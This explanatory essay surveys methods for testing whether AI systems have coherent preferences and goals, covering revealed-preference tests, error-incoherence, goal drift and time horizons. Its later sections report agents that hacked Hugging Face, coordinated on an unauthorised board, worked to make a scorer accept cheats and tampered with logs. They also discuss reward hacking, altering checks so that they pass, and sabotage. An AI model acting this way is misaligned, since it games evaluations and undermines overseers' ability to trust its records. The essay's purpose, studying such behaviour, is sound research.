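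That leaves money pumps, which need assumptions about how the chooser behaves. Suppose a dealer offers to swap the album for the owner's egg, and then offers to swap the egg, less a dollar, back for the album. The owner has no preference in either trade, so he might accept both and lose a dollar. He can avoid this by never taking an option that he ranks below one he turned down earlier. Once he has given up the egg, he refuses the egg less a dollar. This doesn't go against his preferences, because he had none between the album and the egg less a dollar. Thornley proves that this policy never requires a chooser to act against a preference, provided that the chooser has transitive strict preferences, knows what offers are coming and can reason backwards from them. A chooser that doesn't know what offers are coming may still lose money, but its ignorance is then the cause.

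Gustafsson had already argued against policies like this. By the time of the second trade, the owner can no longer keep the egg he started with, so having once turned it down is a sunk cost. In his view, only the options still open should guide the choice. He then constructs a pump that works on anyone who accepts this principle and is also cautious, in the sense of not risking a worse result without any prospect of a better one. Suppose the dealer makes four offers in turn, and the game ends as soon as the owner accepts one:

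1. Keep the egg and pay one coin.
2. Keep the egg and pay two coins.
3. Swap the egg for the album.
4. Swap the egg for the album and pay one coin.

At the fourth offer the owner could accept or refuse. Refusing the third therefore risks leaving him with the album less a coin, and can't lead to anything he ranks above the album, so he would accept the third. At the second offer, then, he is choosing between the egg less two coins and the album, and could choose either. Refusing the first therefore risks paying two coins, and can't lead to anything he ranks above the egg less one coin. So he accepts the first offer and pays the coin, though he could have kept the egg for nothing.

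Someone who follows Thornley's policy escapes this pump too. If they refuse to pay one coin, they will never pay two, and if they refuse the free album, they will never pay for it. The dispute is therefore about whether a rational chooser may take past refusals into account. An investigator can find out what a system does by offering the trades, without settling that dispute. The policy requires memory, so a program that receives each offer as a separate request, with no record of earlier ones, can't follow it.

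### Does it pay to fill the gaps?

Wentworth and Lorell (2023), in *Why Not Subagents?*, make a different case for completeness. They accept that a chooser with gaps might not be exploitable, but argue that it could do better without them. In their example, John and David share a pizza and may swap it for others that come along, but only if both agree. Both like sausage best and cheese least. In between, John ranks pepperoni over mushroom over anchovy, and David ranks anchovy over pepperoni over mushroom. The pair therefore has a gap between mushroom and anchovy and another between anchovy and pepperoni. John vetoes a swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes one from anchovy to pepperoni, so they can't get from mushroom to pepperoni by way of anchovy, although both prefer pepperoni to mushroom.

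John and David could gain by signing a contract. Under it, John gives up his veto on moving from mushroom to anchovy with some probability, and David gives up his veto on moving from anchovy to pepperoni with another. If they set these probabilities so that they end up with anchovy as often as before, the only change is that they sometimes get pepperoni instead of mushroom. A cabinet whose parties can each block a budget has the same kind of gaps in its preferences, and coalition agreements often contain such bargains.

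In the comments on *Why Not Subagents?*, Thornley replied that the example depends on a short-sighted rule that rejects any trade either person dislikes at that moment. If John and David knew they could move from mushroom to anchovy and then to pepperoni, they could plan both trades without giving up their gaps. Wentworth objected that they don't know what pizzas will come along. Thornley answered that they can treat the future as a lottery. If there is a 50 per cent chance that pepperoni will follow, and they would then accept it with probability *p*, taking anchovy now gives them pepperoni with probability 0.5*p* and anchovy otherwise. They can compare this lottery with mushroom, and whichever they choose, they haven't passed up anything they knew to be better.

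Another worry is that choosers who follow such a policy gradually fill their gaps, since each choice commits them to something. Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, studies a closely related rule. He proves that a chooser who follows it never picks a plan it ranks below another available one, even when the outcomes are uncertain, and that some gaps remain however many choices it makes. He gives the example of a hungry and thirsty mule that can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. Once the mule starts walking towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but that doesn't show that it preferred hay.

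Wentworth and Lorell are probably right that a designer who sets a short-sighted system's preferences in advance will often have a reason to fill the gaps in them. But that doesn't show that a system with gaps must be wasting anything, so an investigator should count cycles, but not gaps, as failures of coherence.

### Grace on the pressure to become coherent

Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, makes a weaker claim than the one Thornley attacks. Shah showed that any behaviour fits some utility function, but Grace argues that coherence still matters if it makes some behaviours more likely and others less, even if it rules none out.

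In one of her examples, an assistant program buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It then upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, and later accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 a week for a membership that includes morning classes they can't attend. If the program's choices actually come from a preference for better memberships and a preference for saving money, which it weighs differently in each comparison, then it is wasting money by its own standards and has a reason to change. This is true even though an observer could invent a goal that its choices serve perfectly.

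Grace compares this with two couples in parked cars. One couple is happy to sit there, while the other can't agree on whether to go to the mountains or the sea. Neither car is moving, but the second couple will probably settle the argument eventually and drive off. Likewise, a system might resolve its own conflicts, its makers might resolve them, or more coherent rivals might displace it. She expects the result to be a less wasteful version of the original. For example, a system that values a red ball at anything from 10 to 15 blue ones would probably settle on about 12, rather than start wanting to twitch in some elaborate sequence. Since a system that works both for and against an outcome gets less done, she expects coherence to make systems more goal-directed on average.

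She cautions that nobody knows how strong the pressure is, and that hundreds of thousands of years of it haven't made humans coherent. It also isn't clear that the pressure applies to a system with nothing like preferences inside it. Her argument relies on the representational standard, because it needs preferences that exist apart from the behaviour. Within those limits, the argument seems right, at least for cycles and inconsistent prices. It gives a reason to expect some coherence from systems that people have trained and selected for success, but whether a given system is coherent still needs testing.

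### Afriat's test on a shopping basket

Purchases are good data for such a test because prices determine what else the shopper could have bought. A shopper that buys one basket when it could have afforded another *reveals* that it ranks the first at least as high as the second. If the second basket would have left it with money to spare, it reveals a strict preference, assuming that more is better, because it could have bought the second basket and something extra.

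Suppose a shopper buys only bread and cheese. In week 1, bread costs 1 coin and cheese costs 2, and the shopper buys 2 loaves and 4 cheeses, written (2, 4). In week 2, the prices are reversed and the shopper buys (4, 2). Testing whether these choices fit a single ranking takes three steps.

1. **Direct comparison.** In week 1 the shopper spent 2 × 1 + 4 × 2 = 10 coins. The basket (4, 2) would have cost 4 × 1 + 2 × 2 = 8, so the shopper revealed a strict preference for (2, 4). In week 2 it spent 4 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 10, and (2, 4) would have cost 8, so it revealed a strict preference for (4, 2).
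2. **Chains.** If the shopper revealed that it ranks one basket at least as high as another, and that one at least as high as a third, we link them and rank the first at least as high as the third. With only two baskets there is nothing to link.
3. **Search for contradictions.** We look for a basket that ranks at least as high as another, directly or through a chain, even though the shopper bought the other one when the first would have cost less. Here the two direct comparisons already contradict each other.

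The *generalised axiom of revealed preference*, or GARP, rules out such contradictions. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews 2026) writes *p*ₜ for the prices in week *t* and *x*ₜ for the basket bought. The shopper directly reveals that it ranks *x*ₜ at least as high as *x*ₛ if *p*ₜ · *x*ₛ ≤ *p*ₜ · *x*ₜ. GARP requires that *p*ₛ · *x*ₜ ≥ *p*ₛ · *x*ₛ whenever *x*ₜ is revealed to rank at least as high as *x*ₛ, either directly or through a chain of such rankings.

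Chains matter when there are more goods. Suppose that a second shopper also buys apples. Over three weeks the prices of bread, cheese and apples are (3, 2, 2), (2, 3, 2) and (2, 2, 3), and it buys (1, 2, 0), (0, 1, 2) and (2, 0, 1). This is what each basket would have cost each week:

| | (1, 2, 0) | (0, 1, 2) | (2, 0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Week 1** | 7 (bought) | 6 | 8 |
| **Week 2** | 8 | 7 (bought) | 6 |
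| **Week 3** | 6 | 8 | 7 (bought) |

No two weeks contradict each other. For example, the shopper turned down week 2's basket in week 1, but couldn't have afforded week 1's basket in week 2. Taken together, though, the choices rank week 1's basket above week 2's, week 2's above week 3's, and week 3's above week 1's. This is the same kind of cycle as the mouse's choices among cheese, seeds and chocolate.

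The economist Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that checking for such contradictions is enough. If the purchases satisfy GARP, there is a utility function that the shopper maximises in every week. It is continuous, rises with the amount of every good, and is concave, which means roughly that the shopper likes variety. If the purchases break GARP, no utility function on which more is better can fit them. The proof uses two numbers for every week: *u*ₜ, the utility of the basket, and λₜ > 0, the value of an extra coin. A utility function exists if and only if we can find numbers that satisfy

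*u*ₛ − *u*ₜ ≤ λₜ *p*ₜ · (*x*ₛ − *x*ₜ)

for every pair of weeks. In words, basket *s* can be better than basket *t* by no more than its extra cost in week *t* is worth. For the bread and cheese shopper, this gives *u*₂ − *u*₁ ≤ −2λ₁ and *u*₁ − *u*₂ ≤ −2λ₂. Adding the two gives 0 ≤ −2(λ₁ + λ₂), which is impossible because both λs are positive.

Andrews points out a strength of such theorems. If a set of purchases satisfies GARP, no better test of the same purchases could show that the shopper wasn't maximising something. But many utility functions usually fit those purchases, so we can't tell from them what the shopper was maximising.

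### How bad is a failure?

A record of choices either passes GARP or fails it, and long records rarely pass. *GARP-EFM* (Aguiar and Kashaev, 2026) uses data from an experiment with 50 budgets, in which only 20 of 154 people passed. Investigators therefore also use an index, which *Goodness-of-fit and utility estimation* (2024) describes as a measure of how severely purchases depart from exact maximisation.

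To calculate Afriat's *efficiency index*, we shrink the budgets. We count a comparison only if the other basket would have cost at most a fraction *e* of what the shopper spent, and the index is the largest *e* at which the contradictions disappear. Our first shopper spent 10 coins each week and turned down a basket that cost 8. At *e* = 0.81, the reduced budget is 8.1 coins, enough to buy the other basket with some left over, so the contradiction remains. At *e* = 0.8, the budget is 8 coins, which would leave nothing over in either week, so the contradiction disappears and the index is 0.8. For the second shopper, the index is 6/7, or about 0.86.

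In *The money pump as a measure of revealed preference violations*, Echenique, Lee and Shum (2011) measure how much money a trader could extract from a shopper. The trader could buy (4, 2) for 8 coins at week 1's prices and sell it to our first shopper for 10 at week 2's. The trader could also buy (2, 4) for 8 at week 2's prices and sell it to the same shopper for 10 at week 1's. The trader makes 4 coins out of the 20 the shopper spends, so the *money pump index* is 0.2. The second shopper would lose 3 coins out of 21.

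The two indices can disagree. Suppose our first shopper buys (2, 4) in week 1, as before, but buys (4, 3) in week 2 for 11 coins. In week 1, (4, 3) would have cost exactly 10, so the shopper ranks (2, 4) at least as high. In week 2, (2, 4) would have cost only 8, so the shopper strictly prefers (4, 3). GARP fails, and a trader could extract 3 of the 21 coins spent. But if we shrink week 1's budget by any amount, (4, 3) is out of reach and the contradiction disappears, so the efficiency index is a perfect 1. If the shopper had bought 3.01 cheeses in week 2 instead of 3, that basket would have been unaffordable in week 1. GARP would then hold, and the money pump index would drop from 0.14 to 0.

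Andrews prefers the efficiency index for training language models because it doesn't jump like this. Exact ties can mislead the index, but he shows that they almost never occur when the investigator draws the prices at random. *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles* (2024) describes a looser standard, a model of approximate maximisation, which treats such ties as harmless because it rules out only cycles made entirely of strict preferences. The shopper with the (4, 3) basket meets this standard.

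Aguiar and Kashaev doubt the efficiency index more generally. They cite Nitsch and colleagues (2022), who found that it is very sensitive to how the experiment is designed, and so may not measure a stable feature of a person. A score of 0.95 on one set of budgets may not mean the same as 0.95 on another. The index also depends only on the worst contradiction, so a single odd week can lower the score of a shopper who was consistent for the rest of the year.

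### Would a random shopper pass?

A pass is only informative if an incoherent shopper would probably have failed. We can check this by calculating the test's *power*, which is how often a shopper who chooses at random would fail on the same budgets.

Suppose a shopper with no preferences spends 10 coins each week on bread and cheese, choosing independently each week, with every point on the budget line equally likely. Bread costs 1 coin and cheese 2 in week 1, and the prices are swapped in week 2. The two budget lines cross at 3⅓ loaves and 3⅓ cheeses. In week 1 the shopper can buy anything from 0 to 10 loaves, and the basket would be affordable at week 2 prices only if it has at most 3⅓ loaves, which has a probability of one third. By the same reasoning, the chance that the week 2 basket would be affordable at week 1 prices is also one third. GARP fails only if both happen, so the shopper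 fails one time in nine and passes the other eight.

Observing the shopper for longer helps if the budget lines keep crossing. Suppose that the same two sets of prices alternate, with *n* weeks at each. The random shopper passes only if, for at least one set of prices, none of the baskets it chose at those prices would have been affordable at the other. The probability of this is 2(2/3)ⁿ − (2/3)²ⁿ, which is 8/9 for *n* = 1, about 25 per cent for ten weeks in all and about 3 per cent for twenty. If prices stay the same and only the shopper's income changes, however, the budget lines never cross, so the random shopper always passes, however long the observation lasts.

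Investigators should therefore also report the pass rate and efficiency index of random choosers on the same budgets. With present language models, an investigator can easily generate hundreds of budgets with many goods. Andrews expects these tests to be more demanding than the two-good tests that researchers have borrowed from experiments on people. He also suggests giving the model one role throughout each batch, since there is no obvious reason why its choices as a retired teacher should be consistent with its choices as a stockbroker.

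### Choices between two options

Many outcomes have no price. An investigator can still find out whether a system ranks an extra hospital above a tax cut by asking it to choose between them, and can repeat the test for every other pair of outcomes.

The easiest check is to count the cycles. Three options have three pairs and so 2³ = 8 possible results, of which two are cycles. A system that chooses at random therefore produces a cycle in a quarter of all triples. Ten options have 45 pairs and 120 triples, so we would expect about 30 cycles from random choices. We can count them from the number of pairs that each option wins. If option *i* wins *w*ᵢ of its pairs, the number of cycles among *n* options is

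*n*(*n* − 1)(*n* − 2)/6 − Σ *w*ᵢ(*w*ᵢ − 1)/2.

For example, if cheese beats three other foods and those three beat one another in a circle, the foods have 3, 1, 1 and 1 wins, and there is 4 − 3 = 1 cycle.

Counting treats all cycles alike, although a system that finds two options almost equally good may choose either on a given day. A more forgiving method is to fit *noisy utilities*. We assume that the system has a utility for each option and picks the better one more reliably the larger the difference. A common formula is

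P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*u*_A − *u*_B))).

Suppose a mouse takes cheese over seeds 80 per cent of the time, and seeds over chocolate 70 per cent of the time. The formula gives a difference of ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39 between cheese and seeds and ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.85 between seeds and chocolate. The difference between cheese and chocolate must then be 2.23, so the mouse should take cheese over chocolate about 90 per cent of the time.

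That is a prediction, and the investigator should test it by keeping some pairs out of the fitting. One scale fits the mouse's choices well if the mouse takes cheese over chocolate 88 per cent of the time, and fails if it does so only 30 per cent of the time. This test is needed because the computer will find best-fitting utilities for any set of choices, even random ones. None of the pairs kept back should also appear in the fitting. The investigator should also present each pair in both orders. A program that always takes the first option will seem to have a strong preference for cheese if cheese always comes first. If each order is used equally often, the program will pick each option 50 per cent of the time, and the rule "take the first" will predict every choice.

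These methods usually make the chooser pick one of two options. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) objects that this hides cases where the chooser can't compare the options, and can make a fully rational person look irrational. It makes the same objection to the ratings developers use to train language models. A remedy is to allow the answer "neither" and to add a dollar to one option, as Thornley does. If someone picks the egg over the album half the time, still does so half the time when the egg comes with a dollar, and always picks the egg with a dollar over the egg alone, they have a gap, and no set of noisy utilities can fit all three results.

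Testing the rest of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms requires lotteries among the options. If the fitted scale runs from 0 for nothing to 1 for cheese, a tunnel with a 50 per cent chance of cheese should come out at 0.5. If the system isn't told the probabilities, its own estimates need checking too. Andrews describes a test based on Dutch books. If a model gives rain tomorrow a probability of 0.6 and no rain 0.5, it should pay up to 0.6 coins for a ticket worth 1 coin if it rains, and up to 0.5 coins for one worth 1 coin if it doesn't. Exactly one ticket will pay out, so a model that buys both at those prices spends 1.1 coins to get back 1. The investigator can detect this loss without waiting to see the weather.

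### What a pass leaves open

If a shopper passes GARP on fifty crossing budgets, which a random shopper would almost never do, its choices fit a single ranking for those goods over that period. The ranking may still change next month. A change of taste can also look like incoherence. Suppose our first shopper had a guest in week 1 who loves cheese. Its two baskets then contradict each other only if we assume that it wanted the same things in both weeks. An investigator can test each period separately and then compare them, but each test will have fewer budgets.

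The ranking may also belong to someone other than the shopper. Somebody who buys what is on a neighbour's list will produce receipts that fit the neighbour's preferences. A program with no preferences can also pass the test. If it always spends half its money on bread and half on cheese, whatever they cost, it has an efficiency index of 1 on every set of budgets, because it buys the same things as a shopper who maximises the number of loaves multiplied by the number of cheeses. The program's choices are perfectly coherent, but it pursues no goal, just like a price-comparison program that only sorts the list it receives.

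Passing the test also doesn't show that the ranking guides anything outside it. A person may give completely consistent answers to a questionnaire about charities and donate to none of them. To check whether the ranking guides action, the investigator has to actually offer the chooser the same options, make getting them require some effort or sacrifice, and see whether the chooser works for the ones it ranked highest.

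The economist Amartya Sen raised a more basic objection to all such tests. In *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993), he argued that choices can't be consistent or inconsistent by themselves. Unlike statements, they can't contradict each other, and whether two choices conflict depends on what the chooser is trying to do. In his example, a dinner guest leaves the last apple in a basket but would have taken one if there had been two. She appears to prefer going without an apple in the first case and having one in the second. But both choices make sense if she wants an apple and doesn't want to take the last one.

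Sen's objection leaves the tests useful but changes how we should interpret a failure. GARP assumes that a shopper cares only about what ends up in the basket. A contradiction shows that no single ranking of baskets fits the purchases, perhaps because the shopper is incoherent or cares about something the investigator left out. If the guest also leaves the last biscuit on the plate, we have reason to split her outcomes as Broome split Maurice's, and her choices then fit a ranking.

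## Measuring steadiness across repeated attempts and long tasks

Tests of revealed preference compare choices among different options. Coherence also concerns what a system does when it faces the same situation again. A mouse run through the same maze thirty times might head for the cheese every time, or it might head for the cheese on some runs, the nest on others and a blank wall on the rest. A mouse that always sets off towards the cheese might still give up halfway through a long maze. An investigator needs repeated attempts to detect inconsistency between runs, and long tasks to detect a tendency to give up partway.

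### Bias, variance and error-incoherence

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, wanted to know whether AI systems fail by consistently pursuing the wrong goal or by doing things that serve no goal at all. They gave a model the same task many times and divided its error into two parts. *Bias* is the distance between the model's average answer and the right answer. *Variance* measures how much the individual answers differ from that average. The two parts add up:

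error = bias² + variance.

*Error-incoherence* is the share of a model's error that comes from variance. It ranges from 0, when the model does the same thing every time, to 1, when all of the error comes from variance. For a set of questions, Hägele and colleagues divide the sum of the variances by the sum of the errors.

Suppose a question has three options, A, B and C, and A is right. We can write an answer as three numbers, with 1 for the chosen option and 0 for the others, so the right answer is (1, 0, 0) and B is (0, 1, 0). The squared distance between them is 1 + 1 = 2. If a model answers B half the time and C half the time, its average answer is (0, ½, ½), and bias² is 1 + ¼ + ¼ = 1.5. Each answer differs from the average by ½ in two places, so the variance is ¼ + ¼ = 0.5. The error is their sum, 2, and the error-incoherence is the variance divided by the error, 0.5/2 = 0.25.

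| Answers over many attempts | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always B | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| B and C equally often | 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| A, B and C equally often | 1.33 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.5 |
| A nine times in ten, otherwise B | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.9 |

The third model guesses at random but scores only 0.5. When a model gives one answer per attempt and we use squared error, it can score above 0.5 on a question only if it chooses the right answer more often than a random guesser would. The fourth model is usually right and makes the same mistake whenever it is wrong, yet it has the highest score. If a model makes only one kind of mistake, in a share *q* of its attempts, its error-incoherence is 1 − *q*. A high score therefore doesn't show that a model's mistakes differ from one another. To find out whether they do, an investigator has to look at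 the failed attempts separately.

Hägele and colleagues mostly use a version of the measure based on the logarithms of probabilities, and they report that squared error gives the same overall pattern.

### Longer attempts and larger models

The experiments covered Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family of open models, all current in the summer of 2025. The models answered multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, repaired faulty software, and answered questions such as whether they would accept being disconnected. Hägele and colleagues collected at least 30 attempts at each question. For the science and general knowledge questions, they made three attempts with each of ten sets of worked examples in the input. For the 500 software repairs, they recorded which checks the repaired program passed on each of 30 runs.

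They then sorted the questions by how much reasoning the models wrote before answering. Error-incoherence rose with the length of the reasoning, and in the software repairs it rose with the number of actions. To separate length from difficulty, they divided the attempts at each question into a longer and a shorter half. The longer half had clearly higher error-incoherence, although the two halves were about equally accurate. But telling the models to reason for longer slightly reduced error-incoherence in all of them except Sonnet 4.

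Averaging *E* independent attempts reduces the variance to 1/*E* of its original value and leaves the bias unchanged. For the random guesser in the table, averaging pairs of answers halves the variance to 0.33, so the error falls to 1 and the error-incoherence to 0.33. Hägele and colleagues confirmed the effect with up to 32 attempts by o4-mini. The method is of little use to a system that acts in the world, because it can't average the results of repeated actions such as sending an email.

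On easy questions, larger Qwen3 models had lower error-incoherence than smaller ones. On the hardest questions, error-incoherence stayed level or rose with model size, though the trend was noisy. The larger models made fewer errors throughout, so where error-incoherence rose, bias fell faster than variance.

Hägele and colleagues also trained their own small models to move step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the models got larger, their bias fell much faster than their variance. They infer that the models learned the right objective before they learned to pursue it reliably. These models always gave the same output for the same position, so the variation came from 4,096 different starting points and not from repeated attempts at one task. The experiment is therefore closer to a test of whether a model can reach its goal from different starting points.

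### A ranking of sixty people, animals, organisations and programs

The paper takes its name from an earlier idea, that more intelligent things tend to be less coherent, or more of a "hot mess". In *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment* (2023), the machine-learning researcher Sohl-Dickstein tested this with the help of 14 acquaintances who had research experience in neuroscience, machine learning or both. Four people together listed 60 entities, including AI models, animals and other organisms, famous people, and institutions such as companies and governments. Five people then ranked all 60 by intelligence, and six ranked them by coherence. None of the participants did both rankings or knew the hypothesis.

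Within each category, the raters ranked the more intelligent entities as less coherent. They also judged AI models far less coherent than living creatures of similar intelligence. The raters largely agreed about intelligence, but their coherence rankings differed widely. Sohl-Dickstein calls the study a pilot and suspects that the raters understood the question in different ways. He had asked how well an entity's behaviour fits one fixed utility function, how well it fits a consistent set of goals, and how far it avoids undermining itself. A person with many interests may fit a single utility function poorly but still avoid undermining themselves.

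The ranking could also reflect how well people understand other creatures. Sohl-Dickstein suggests that crows may be as coherent as sea anemones, but that we understand less of what a crow does. The survey is therefore evidence of how a few scientists see intelligence and coherence, but it can't establish whether a government or a crow really works against itself.

### Objections to the measure

Hard questions could produce both long reasoning and varied answers without the length causing the variation. Hägele and colleagues accept that sorting questions by reasoning length also sorts them by difficulty, so they compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question. That helps, but the question itself could still explain the link. On many questions, a short argument can plausibly lead to only one or two of the options, whereas a long one could lead to any of them. Longer attempts would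 then vary more whatever model was answering. The link with length is still useful for predicting where a model's answers will vary, but it doesn't show that a model loses track of a goal as it reasons.

A post titled *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* argues more broadly that the paper defines "incoherence" technically but draws conclusions that rely on the word's ordinary meaning. Under the technical definition, a very capable model whose few errors come almost entirely from variance is highly incoherent, while a broken program that always gives the same wrong answer is perfectly coherent. The post also describes the results on model size as mixed at best. For example, larger Gemma3 models had lower error-incoherence on four of the five groups of general knowledge questions.

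One of the paper's authors replied beneath the post that the word had caused confusion and that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be more exact. The author named two other senses of coherence that the paper didn't study: how few errors a model makes, and whether the errors within a single attempt resemble each other. The author also agreed that some of the writing overstated what the results imply for AI safety. In their revised summary, Hägele and colleagues use the term "error incoherence" and call its relationship with model intelligence inconsistent.

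The criticism about meaning seems right. Error-incoherence describes errors relative to a target the experimenter set. A model that always answers B may be pursuing another goal, or it may believe B is true. Low error-incoherence therefore isn't evidence of a wrong goal unless something else rules out a mistaken belief.

High error-incoherence isn't evidence that a system has no goal, either. Hägele and colleagues count the consistent pursuit of a wrong objective as bias, which works if the system pursues it on most attempts. But if a system sabotages one repair in a hundred, always in the same way and for the same purpose, and does the other 99 correctly, the formula above gives it an error-incoherence of 0.99.

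A system may also reach one goal by varied means. A reader of the critical post gave the example of games in which the best strategy is to randomise. A good player of rock, paper, scissors chooses among the three moves at random with equal probability, because a skilled opponent could exploit any pattern. The player's moves will vary a lot if they are scored against a fixed "right" move, but total winnings over thousands of games will vary very little. Similarly, a mouse may take a different route each day and still always reach the cheese.

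The remedy is to measure outcomes instead of actions. Hägele and colleagues do this for the software repairs by counting two different repairs as the same result if they pass the same checks. For the open-ended safety questions, they instead convert each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and measure how widely the lists are spread, so two answers that reach the same decision for different reasons would count as variation.

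An investigator who suspects a particular goal can adapt the method by treating that goal's outcome as the target. Suppose a model fails to produce a working program in 20 of 30 attempts. If in 18 of those 20 it altered the checks so that they passed, most of its failures have the same result, and "make the checks pass" is worth testing as a goal. If the 20 failures all have different results, there is much less consistency for a goal to explain.

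### Drift during a long task

Repeated short attempts can't reveal whether a system keeps pursuing a goal for hours. *Goal drift* is a system's tendency to move away from the goal in its original instructions as time passes. A system can drift without varying between attempts. For example, a mouse that always follows the smell of cheese for ten junctions and then turns back to the nest is drifting, but its error-incoherence is 0 because it does the same thing on every run.

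*Technical Report* (2025) measured goal drift in language-model agents (models running in a loop with tools). The agents either faced competing goals in their surroundings or first had to pursue another goal as a means to the original one. The experiments compared the agents' behaviour with a neutral baseline, over inputs of more than 100,000 tokens (words or word fragments). All the agents drifted more when the task required them to adapt over a long period and something in their surroundings pushed them towards another goal. The effect varied greatly in size between more and less capable agents.

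The report also found evidence about the cause: the agents became more likely to continue patterns in their input as it grew longer. A model in a loop reads its own earlier actions at every step, so a few hundred actions of one kind make another of the same kind more likely. The original instruction is still in the input, but is now a small part of it. An agent that has spent a long time on a means to its goal may then continue with it after it stops being useful.

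More recent agents do better on this test. In *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), the agents had to maximise a fictional hedge fund's profits in a stock-trading simulation, and they mostly kept to the goal even under pressure to abandon it. But when the experimenters gave them a history in which a weaker agent had already drifted, the stronger agents often continued the drift. How well an agent followed the required priority among instructions was a poor predictor of whether it would resist this drift.

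This second result makes the first harder to interpret. If an agent has served its goal from the beginning, "pursue the profits" and "do more of the same" predict the same next step. We can tell the two hypotheses apart only when the agent's earlier actions worked against the goal. In those cases, "do more of the same" often predicted the next step better, even though the agent still had information about the goal.

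A more charitable explanation is that the agent may be reading the history as evidence that the goal has changed, just as an employee who takes over a half-finished project may reasonably treat a predecessor's decisions as a sign of what the employer wants. *Inherited Goal Drift* found that ambiguous instructions sometimes made the agents less stable, which partly fits this explanation. An investigator could check by stating in the input that the earlier decisions were mistakes. An agent firmly committed to the goal should then return to it.

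### How long a task a model can finish

METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a task takes a skilled person when the model completes it half the time. A long horizon requires steadiness because mistakes accumulate. If a task has *n* steps, each of which succeeds with probability *p*, and a single mistake ruins the task, the model finishes with probability *p*ⁿ. At *p* = 0.99 the chance falls to one half after about 69 steps, and at *p* = 0.999 after about 693. A model that detects and corrects its mistakes can complete longer tasks with the same *p*.

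In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR estimated that time horizons had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with 109 days on its earlier set of tasks. Changing the tasks lowered the estimated time horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35 and 57 per cent, and raised those of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 by 55 and 11 per cent. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different distribution of difficulty. Each estimate therefore describes a model on a particular set of tasks, just as Afriat's efficiency index describes a shopper on a particular set of budgets. METR's page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) lists an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and warns that METR's current tasks can't reliably measure anything above 16 hours.

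A reader of the critical post asked how models could be getting more incoherent while companies compete to extend these horizons. The two trends are compatible. Suppose a small model has a bias² of 0.4 and a variance of 0.4 on some task, and a larger one has 0.01 and 0.09. Total error falls from 0.8 to 0.1, so the larger model can finish much longer tasks, but error-incoherence rises from 0.5 to 0.9.

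Time horizons are evidence that a model can keep working towards a result somebody else has specified. They measure success at set tasks, so they don't show whether the model would pursue the result without being told to, or what it was doing in the half of its attempts that failed.

### Inferring a motive from records

Sometimes an investigator has only the records left after an event. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how two METR staff members and a colleague from the research organisation Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating why. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated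 from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unauthorised board, and 700 of them took part in the attack.

METR concluded that the agents' main motive seemed to be to understand how the test's scoring program worked, rather than to steal the answers. An agent that only wants the answers should stop when it has a way to pass, while one that is interested in the scorer should keep finding out what it accepts. Greenblatt (2026), the investigator from Redwood Research, reports in a summary of the findings that the agents had a general way to cheat within four hours, and then worked together for days to get the scorer to accept cheats. That fits an interest in the scorer much better than a search for answers.

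It is less clear whether understanding the scorer was the aim or only a means to a high score, because we would expect days of effort on the scorer in either case. A MEG score can't distinguish the two either. METR is suitably cautious and claims only what the motive seemed to be.

The records were also imperfect. noze reports that 7 per cent of the transcripts the investigators examined were spoofed, and Greenblatt says the agents tried to tamper with logs. If a system can write its own records, an account of its reasons needs support from records the system couldn't alter, such as those on other companies' computers.

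In the incident, hundreds of agents worked for days towards something nobody had asked them to do, which is evidence against the claim that AI systems fail only at random. Hägele and colleagues don't make that claim. They expect that models may coherently pursue badly chosen goals that people trained them on, and they recommend more research on *reward hacking*, in which a system gets a high score without doing the task as intended. Trying to deceive a scorer is a plausible example.

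For measuring steadiness, though, the 700 agents are closer to one long attempt than to 700 repeated attempts with the same result, because they read one another's messages. An agent with no prior interest in the scorer could have picked up that interest from the board, much as the trading agents picked up drift from a weaker agent's history. Finding out whether each agent would have pursued the scorer by itself would require running many of them again without the board.

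## Changing the situation and examining the inner workings

Running OpenAI's agents again without their message board would be an *intervention*, in which the investigator changes one thing on purpose and checks whether the behaviour changes too. Interventions are necessary because a habit and a goal can produce the same behaviour as long as the situation doesn't change.

Suppose a mouse has found cheese in the left arm of a maze every morning for weeks, and now goes left on nine runs out of ten. "It wants the cheese" and "it turns left out of habit" both give a left turn a probability of 0.9, so watching another hundred runs wouldn't help us choose between them. Now suppose the mouse stops liking cheese. If it was going left to get the cheese, it no longer has a reason to prefer either arm, and the probability of a left turn should drop to about 0.5. If it was turning left out of habit,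 the probability should stay at 0.9. Ten left turns in a row would then be (0.9/0.5)¹⁰, or about 357, times as probable if the mouse was following a habit as if it was going for the cheese.

### Making the reward worthless

Psychologists call this test *outcome devaluation*. Adams and Dickinson (1981) ran the classic version in *Instrumental Responding Following Reinforcer Devaluation*. Hungry rats pressed a lever to earn one kind of food pellet and received another kind whatever they did. Adams and Dickinson then gave some rats an aversion to the earned pellets and others an aversion to the free ones by injecting them, after they ate those pellets, with lithium chloride, which makes rats feel ill. The rats could then press the lever again, but no pellets came. Those averse to the earned pellets pressed less than those averse to the free ones.

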